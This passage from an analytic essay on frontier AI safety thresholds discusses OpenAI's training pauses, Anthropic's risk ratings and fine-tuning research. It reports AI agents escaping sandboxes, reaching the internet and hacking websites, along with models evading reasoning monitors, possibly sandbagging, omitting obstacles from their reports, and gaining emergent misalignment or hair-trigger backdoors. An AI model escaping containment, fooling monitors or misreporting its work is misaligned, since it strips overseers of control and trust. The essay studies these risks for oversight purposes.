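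A better threshold would limit the change in behaviour, such as the difference in scores when the evaluator states the test's correct purpose. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and real behaviour directly. The measurement also depends on honest written reasoning. If training penalised a model for mentioning tests, it might stop mentioning them, so the guidelines recommend hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders that assign rewards.

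By November 18, OpenAI had adopted a stricter rule for its research stage, under which frontier models in training have no live internet access. It isolates them with virtual machines, sandboxes that restrict what a program can reach, and barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. During training, OpenAI also tests how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

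Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors receive access to training checkpoints and other materials as needed for each evaluation. Outside access during training is valuable because a company can otherwise choose which checkpoints anyone else sees.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

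OpenAI paused training twice within two months, which shows that a company can decide to pause even when no score has crossed a limit.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | A configuration error that let a research model reach the internet |
| Main activity that stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days |
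| Work during the pause | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Attempts by teams of AI agents to break out |
| Basis for resuming | Workloads had to meet a higher security standard | Fixes to the flaws found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The August decision drew on evidence about both capability and containment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed Astra's Critical rating, so the early evidence about that model was not a false alarm.

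OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff reviewed workloads one by one and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Before starting its largest planned run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour, the safeguards and alignment. This is a sensible way to gather evidence because a small run carries less risk than a large one, but the smaller model may behave differently from the larger one.

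The new monitoring system also has a delay. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is shorter than the wait between monthly tests, but still a long time to leave a model running if it can attack other computers.

The model that reached the internet in September used its access to query a public chatbot. The access was limited, but it was direct evidence that containment had failed again. During the pause, OpenAI's red-teaming agents found more flaws. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with other agents they were supposed to be isolated from, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

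OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on October 1. According to The Tribune, the company had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitoring. This criterion is weak because it does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that monitoring would detect too late.

Failed escape attempts are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A training run with a million similar opportunities could then produce thousands of escapes. Red-teaming agents that try hard to escape provide a tougher test than ordinary training, but the safety case should still include the number of attempts.

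Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

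In both cases, OpenAI chose the trigger, gathered the evidence and decided when to resume. A numerical condition written before the pause would have been easier for others to check.

### Does pausing on weak evidence cost too much?

Evidence from the middle of a training run is noisy, and the model will have changed by the next test. OpenAI reports that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A pause leaves expensive computers idle and can help competitors. If a less careful competitor takes the lead, the pause might increase the overall risk.

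These costs are a good argument against pausing at the alert limit. In the invented example, a model that scores 27% has a corrected estimate of 33%. Its chance of being over the threshold is about 0.5%, well below the 9% that is acceptable for contained training. The developer should start preparing at 27% but has no reason to stop training.

The argument fails at 42%, where the model has a 38% chance of being above the threshold. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a false clearance as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 for proceeding and 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 for stopping. The evidence is still weak, in that the model is probably below the threshold, but the expected loss from proceeding is about six times as large.

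A short pause also requires less evidence than a long one. If the pause costs a tenth as much as the stop in this example and prevents the same harm, the acceptable chance falls from 9% to 1%, which corresponds to a score of 29%. But the developer has to use the time to improve its safeguards or its evidence, because restarting the same run in the same environment two weeks later would only postpone the harm.

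In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that any list of early warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally so, and that society should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. The point about missing signs is persuasive, and it means a score below the alert limit can't establish safety on its own. It is less helpful for deciding when to end a particular pause, because no list of warning signs will ever be complete.

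OpenAI's pauses are a poor example of stopping on weak evidence, because its models had broken into other companies' systems before the August pause and another model had reached the internet before the September one. The work that followed found real flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. Nobody can measure the attacks that the pauses prevented, so whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks remains a matter of judgement.

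Losing ground to competitors is the hardest consequence of stopping for a company to reduce alone. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. If competitors had to stop at the same point, each would lose less ground by stopping. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

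## Limits for internal use and public release

After training a model, its developer decides whether to let employees use it and whether to release it to the public. Employees are few and known to the developer, but they may connect the model to internal messages, code and infrastructure. Public release gives far more people access, and the developer knows little about most of them.

### Why internal use needs its own assessment

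During internal use, the main danger is that the model does harm on its own, for example by bypassing security restrictions or sending confidential data to an outside address. After release, customers may also deliberately use the model to do harm. OpenAI lists separate safety arguments for these two dangers in its *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Danger from the model itself | Danger from malicious users |
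|---|---|---|
| Where it matters most | Internal use | Public release |
| Arguments a developer can make | The model can't do the harm alone, it reliably follows instructions or human values, oversight would stop it, or it lacks the necessary permissions | The model refuses even under attack, monitoring stops users before they do much harm, or only trustworthy people get access |
| Useful evidence | Propensity tests, and attempts to evade the monitoring or escape from isolation | Capability tests, and attacks on the refusals, filters and identity checks |
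| What a test easily misses | Rare behaviour | Persistence |

Determined users may get past a filter that held up in testing because they make more attempts than testers do. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of requests for dangerous help, and 10,000 people each try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, each person has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once, so about 950 succeed. If the developer closes each account after five attempts, and nobody opens a new one, the number falls to about 50. The developer therefore has to test the filter and the account checks together.

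Rare behaviour matters because a company may run its model very many times. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, describes 141,006 evaluation runs in which models had unintended internet access. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of finding none. If employees started 100,000 such runs a day, they could expect about two incidents a day. Ordinary office work gives a model less reason to hack anything, so the rate there is probably lower. But Anthropic discovered the incidents only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

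Developers could once treat internal use as a short stage before release, but some internal models may now never be released, and assessments done only at release would miss them. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. By August, it had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

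The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a more general reason in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which is that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI reviews internal and external deployment separately, and also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal use and began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, a review before internal use is much shorter than the full review, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on evidence from older checkpoints. He suggests that the full review should perhaps come before widespread internal use. That order makes sense for a model the company never intends to release, because there will be no later release review to catch problems the shorter review missed.

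Suppose that, for the invented developer, a false clearance before unrestricted internal use is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. This ratio falls between the 10 for contained training and the 1,000 for irreversible release. It gives an acceptance limit of 29%, so the model, at 42%, fails.

The developer could still offer employees a restricted version. A model with this score passes only at a cost ratio of about 1.6 or less, so the restrictions would have to prevent about 98% of the expected harm. Removing internet access and permission to change important code might achieve this, but the developer would have to test the restrictions to show it, since the 200 tasks measure only what the model can do.

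### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while one at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical | What High requires |
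|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before public release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
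| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 | Strong security |

The High level mainly restricts deployment, although its security requirements also apply during development. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

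OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then judges the scores together with the other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. If no test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the level. The invented model, which scored 42% against a threshold of 50%, could therefore pass without a guard band.

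OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI commits to taking this uncertainty into account but doesn't specify how large the allowance should be. For a model that may be sandbagging, it proposes either improving elicitation or using a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

These rules date from April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 18, 2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) both reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by late November, when it was still assigning models to the same levels.

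The delay matters because the 2025 version does not specify safeguards for Critical models. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "cannot rule out" standard

On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it restricted work on the model before it knew whether Astra had. OpenAI did not publish a probability, but a hypothetical one shows why the restriction was reasonable.

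Suppose there was a 30% chance that Astra was Critical, and a false clearance would be 10 times as harmful as a needless stop. At that ratio, the highest acceptable chance of Astra being Critical is 9%, so it was better to stop any work that lacked stricter security.

Suppose OpenAI runs a further test that 80% of Critical models pass but only 5% of other models do. If Astra passes, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that it is Critical rises from 30% to 87%. If Astra fails, the chance falls to 8%. That one result could be enough for OpenAI to end a precaution and continue contained training, but 8% would still be far too high for an irreversible release.

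OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded from further evidence that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the Critical designation.

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model that has crossed a threshold, provided it has stronger safeguards.

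After September 1, the release decision therefore depended on uncertainty about the safeguards. If unrestricted access to a Critical model would cause 1,000 times as much harm as withholding it, release is better only when the safeguards prevent more than 99.9% of the harm from unrestricted access. A capability test can't show whether they do. OpenAI would need to know how often attackers get past the refusals and how often the wrong people join the group with full access.

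### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI based its next decision on propensity rather than capability. It shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI explained only that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the two models. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High in AI self-improvement. The framework requires only strong security for a High rating in self-improvement, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks.

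On most alignment tests, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they were initially less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals). OpenAI adjusted the refusals in response. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

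| Model | Decision | Main evidence | Limit | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Release with restricted cyber functions | Tests of cyber capability | Critical level, defined in words | "Cannot rule out" in August, a definite finding in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | More deception than in its predecessor | OpenAI's safety standards, without a published number | None published |
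| GPT-6.2 Astra | Release | Similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, worse on some | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra | None in the card's highlights |

The card's highlights compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. Outsiders can't tell from them how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6.1 Astra, or how close either model is to the limit. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but readers can't work out the rule from these results.

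Mowshowitz also doubts that similar scores mean similar safety. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that safety has worsened. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but only 8% of test tasks, because it recognises some of the tests and behaves better in them. A newer model that misbehaves in 20% of real tasks could also score 8% if it recognised more of the tests. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but its greater evaluation awareness makes the comparison with the older model less reliable.

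A model's ability to evade monitors is a more direct problem for internal use. The harm that gets through depends on how often the model misbehaves, multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that monitors miss. If that share rises from 5% to 10%, the harm doubles even if the model misbehaves no more often. A developer that sets a limit only on how often the model misbehaves would see no change.

The biological results raise a similar doubt about capability. Scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly, which worries Mowshowitz because the model might be holding back. The fall could also be noise, but nobody can tell without error bars.

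### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. In February 2026, it considered the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not negligible. In its August report, it rated a similar risk, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, as low. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change.

The argument behind the rating divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, Mowshowitz explains, the risk is

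risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total is the sum of the three terms, and Anthropic argues that each is small. For example, it considers broad unknown misalignment very unlikely, and it thinks its monitoring would probably prevent most of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic's other threat models, on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, are less formal.

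Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. Several parts also depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning in ways that monitors can't see. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The effect of such a shared assumption can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance that tests miss it, and a 10% chance that monitoring then fails too. If these are independent, the chance of undetected, unstopped misalignment is 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance that the model has covert abilities that defeat both the tests and the monitoring. The result is

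0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.6%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a 5% doubt about one claim can multiply the final risk by six.

Anthropic's monitoring checks some internal traffic only in small samples, and Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of what it leaves out. A second stage removes false alarms so that researchers can review about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. It cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but for two of the monitored categories it also removes most of the true positives. A model that misbehaves repeatedly will probably still get caught if these losses are random, but it might never be caught if they follow a pattern.

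Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a risk rating of very low, but it chose low because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz objects that one of Anthropic's own claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at low, which would make an overall rating of very low hard to defend. He is inclined to call the risk medium, and he knows of no strict definition that separates the three ratings.

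The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from very low to low, although the models had not changed. The earlier rating had depended on a safeguard that was partly switched off, so a developer needs to check that its safeguards are running as well as how good they are.

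### AI research automation after the tests saturated

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the August rating as low, with noticeably less conviction than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated. (The article describes this low rating as unchanged, which doesn't match the February report. A revision between the two reports might explain the difference.)

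A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer tell them apart. A saturated test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, because a model far above the threshold would get much the same score. Anthropic therefore had to look for other evidence.

CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, solves reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

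The 22-point gap satisfies the 5% rule if the standard uncertainty is below 13.5 points. Random error from the choice of tasks is unlikely to be that large, since even 13 independent problems would be enough to keep it below that limit. The main uncertainty is in the 85% figure, because nobody has yet seen a model that can replace the research staff or knows what one would score.

Part of Model 2's 8-point lead may also come from how Anthropic chose the problems. It removed those that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score, but kept those that only Model 2 solves reliably. If the full lead is real, three more gains of that size would bring a model past 85%, so a developer should probably begin preparing now.

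Anthropic also tracks the speed of AI progress. Its threshold is reached when AI automation doubles the earlier pace, which the company treats as an early warning of much faster acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI help had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The speedup is harder to measure than a test score because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

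Anthropic compares new models with a trend line of general capability, and its Mythos models are several months ahead of the trend. Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause this jump. The trend alone can't show whether that is true, because a jump caused by AI assistance would look the same on the graph as one caused by a better training method that humans found.

### METR's review of the February report

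METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the survey and the limited choice of answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

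The miscount has little effect on the uncertainty. If all 16 employees had said no, up to 17% of similar employees might still have said yes, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the figure would be 18%. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not help if the employees all misjudged the model in the same way.

METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This objection is stronger than the one about sample size, because even a perfect survey about full replacement would leave out a danger that could arrive earlier.

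METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. This is reasonable evidence about the model's actual risk, but it could not have justified the release because it did not exist yet. Such evidence becomes available only after a developer has taken the risk, so the release decision has to be justified by what the developer knew at the time.

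METR, an outside reviewer with access to some non-public material, found a counting error, a weak method and a missing argument in one section. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is authorised to request such a review, did not request one for Anthropic's August report.

### The safety margin in the European code

AI developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to include a safety margin when they compare a model with that level. They should continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable.

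The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. A model's abilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have been wrong (for example, because of poor elicitation), and safeguards may fail or attackers may get around them. The margin therefore covers more than a guard band based only on a test's error.

The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". It doesn't set a size, a formula or an acceptable chance of error, or say whether the margin should be larger for public release than for internal use. Developers can also express their risk tiers in different units, so two companies could both report a 10% margin and mean different things.

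For the invented developer, a calculated margin would start from the acceptance limit of 33%, which allows for test error and the elicitation gap. If better tools will raise the model's score by 1 point a month after release, and the developer wants its finding to hold for six months, the limit falls to 27%. It would fall further if the developer also relied on imperfect safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. A developer that chose a 5-point margin without calculating it could still claim to follow the same code.

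The code could leave the size unspecified but still require developers to publish the calculation. A regulator could then see which of the three uncertainties a company had left out.

### Verbal ratings and numerical limits

Anthropic's decision to raise its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty works like a guard band one category wide. This approach is cautious and lets Anthropic consider evidence that has no natural unit, such as a series of security incidents. If experts had invented the inputs, a number such as 0.6% would only have hidden their disagreement, even though it might have seemed more rigorous.

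The disadvantage of rating risk in words is that the rating can stay the same while the risk changes greatly. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "very low" covers a hundredfold range of risk, the risk could double six times without leaving the category. Each doubling would look small, and none would require a new decision on its own.

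"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for starting a precaution because it requires action before a developer knows that a model is dangerous and, like a guard band, gives developers a reason to measure better. OpenAI could act on Astra in August without first agreeing on a probability, and the later finding supported the decision.

It is a poor standard for ending one. Nobody can ever completely rule out that a capable model has a hidden ability, so a developer has to decide how much doubt to ignore, and the phrase "rule out" doesn't specify how much. Developers could honestly use the same words while requiring different scores. In the invented example, a developer that wants to be 95% sure can rule out a crossing at a measured score of 33%, but the score would have to be 29% for 99% confidence and 24% for 99.9%.

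The best defence of verbal standards is that good judgement matters more than a fixed limit, especially when a test fails to measure what it was meant to. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it stays below a threshold. But he also expects them to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it and seems harmless. He would prefer them to keep their commitments even then, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount a result.

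A numerical limit makes such an exception visible. It would be most useful for deciding whether a model may move to the next stage, provided the developer also publishes the uncertainty and the acceptable chance of error. For overall risk, where any exact number would be mostly guesswork, a developer could keep verbal ratings but define each as a range, such as less than one chance in 1,000 a year for "very low". Reviewers could then dispute a rating without having to guess what it meant.

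## What fine-tuning does to earlier results

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so earlier test results describe a different version of the model. How much this matters depends on who does the fine-tuning and who can test the new version.

| Who tunes the model | Earlier results at risk | Who can catch the change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Capability, propensity and safeguards | The developer, before it replaces the old version |
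| A customer, through the developer's interface | Mainly refusals and propensity, but also capability if the customer has specialist data | The developer, which can test or delete the variant on its servers |
| Anyone who has the published weights | Capability, propensity and safeguards | Nobody reliably |

A customer who tunes a model through an interface leaves the developer's external filters in place, unlike someone who runs the published weights.

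### Lost refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on common, harmless data sets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its interface. A developer therefore can't protect a model's refusals just by screening customers' data for harmful examples.

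More recently, *SafeTune* (2026) trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful requests the model refused on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. A hospital that checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals.

Repairing the model was also risky, and because a repair is another update, it needs its own tests. A mild correction to the weights raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, but a similar correction at full strength cut it to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

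In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They trained a model on harmless questions, once with answers written by people and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers weakened its refusals much less, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from new content or a new style rather than from the training process.

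Fine-tuning does not always cause this damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly shared variants of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official chat versions. Positive numbers in the table mean the variants did better.

| Average change, in percentage points | Eight Llama variants | Four Qwen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Safe handling of harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
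| Safe handling of cyber-misuse requests | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama averages overstate the effect of fine-tuning because one of the eight models counted as variants is the base model, which had no chat or safety training. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse. The Qwen variants mainly became worse at answering harmless questions, so a test that only counted refusals would have made some of them look safer.

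A variant's stated purpose was a poor guide to its safety. A Llama variant whose maker had deliberately weakened its refusals lost 1.9 points on harmful requests, while a Qwen variant for programming lost 13.5. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented variants and included some intentionally unsafe ones, so their averages don't describe public variants in general. But their results show that an organisation can't infer a variant's safety from its original model or stated purpose.

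### Less consistent scores

Fine-tuning also makes safety scores more uncertain. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 checkpoints and gave each 440 unsafe requests. Scores from repeated tests of the same model usually varied more after fine-tuning than before.

They also trained several copies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%. The range of five normally distributed results is 2.33 standard deviations on average, so this spread implies a standard deviation of about

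9 / 2.33 = 3.9 points

The choice of 440 requests contributes only about 2 points. The 3.9 points come from randomness in both the training and the answers, and most other cases varied less.

A developer that tests the exact copy of a model it will deploy can ignore the differences between copies. But if it tests one copy and assumes that others trained the same way are equally safe, it has to include those differences in its uncertainty. An interface that lets thousands of customers fine-tune a model creates this problem on a large scale.

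The choice of grader can change the conclusion too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless data sets. Some models learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, an AI model that checks answers for harmful content, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

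Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard throughout and found that safety usually worsened early in training and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model had become less safe on average, and one had become safer. They also used a second grader to check whether the models complied with unsafe requests, and its results often differed from Llama Guard's. A developer that wants to know whether an update weakened its safeguards should therefore use the same requests and grader before and after, and read a sample of the answers.

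### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it helps people who ask for harmful things. It can also make a model misbehave when nobody asks for harm, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures refusals separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

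Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained models to write code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models, especially GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, then behaved badly in response to unrelated questions. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the training data presented as educational.

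The measured size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on their 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts. One was an unfinished sentence about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while a version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

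Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it with both random seeds tested, and both models had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one seed, so a developer that trained a single copy could have missed the problem.

Their definition probably undercounts the changes a developer would care about. They compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to isolate the effect of the insecure examples. But training on secure code also made some models slightly worse. A developer replacing a model in service needs to know the total change from the old version, whatever caused it.

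*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. Not all of these results are robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a few good examples could make a misaligned model behave well again. But much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and it weakened once the researchers made the lengths similar.

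Stopping the training early may help. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. But a lack of significance is weak evidence of safety, because a test can easily miss a small change.

Some remedies may also hide misalignment from standard tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research on three remedies that developers use in practice. The remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared when the prompt contained certain triggers, including harmless ones. A retest with the original questions might not include those triggers.

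### Hair-trigger alignment

If fine-tuning can undo a good result, a developer might hope to find out beforehand which models are vulnerable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, can't guarantee this. Their argument has four premises:

1. A black-box test can distinguish two models only if they answer some input differently.
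2. Models with different weights can give exactly the same answers.
3. The effect of a training step depends on the weights, so two such models can behave differently afterwards.
4. A large model has enough spare weights that someone can choose them to keep its present answers but produce a forbidden answer after one training step on given data.

Therefore, no amount of black-box testing can certify that a model will stay safe after an update, even if the update's data is completely harmless.

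A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates the second and third premises. Suppose its answer to an input x is a × b × x. With a = 1 and b = 1, or with a = 10 and b = 0.1, the answer is always x, so no black-box test can tell the two versions apart. Now train each for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2. The usual training rule for squared error, with a step size of 0.1, gives

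first version: (1 + 0.1 × 1) × (1 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.21

second version: (10 + 0.1 × 0.1) × (0.1 + 0.1 × 10) = 11.01

The first version now outputs 1.21, slightly closer to the correct answer than before, while the second outputs 11.01. The fourth premise is plausible because real models have billions of weights. Bakman and colleagues prove it for a simplified network under mild conditions, and show that the number of hidden failures can grow with the number of spare weights.

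They then trained two language models to behave well at first and badly after one update on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. The table shows the share of safe responses to the 500 harmful requests in AdvBench before and after that update.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly (other instructions) | After GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
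| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
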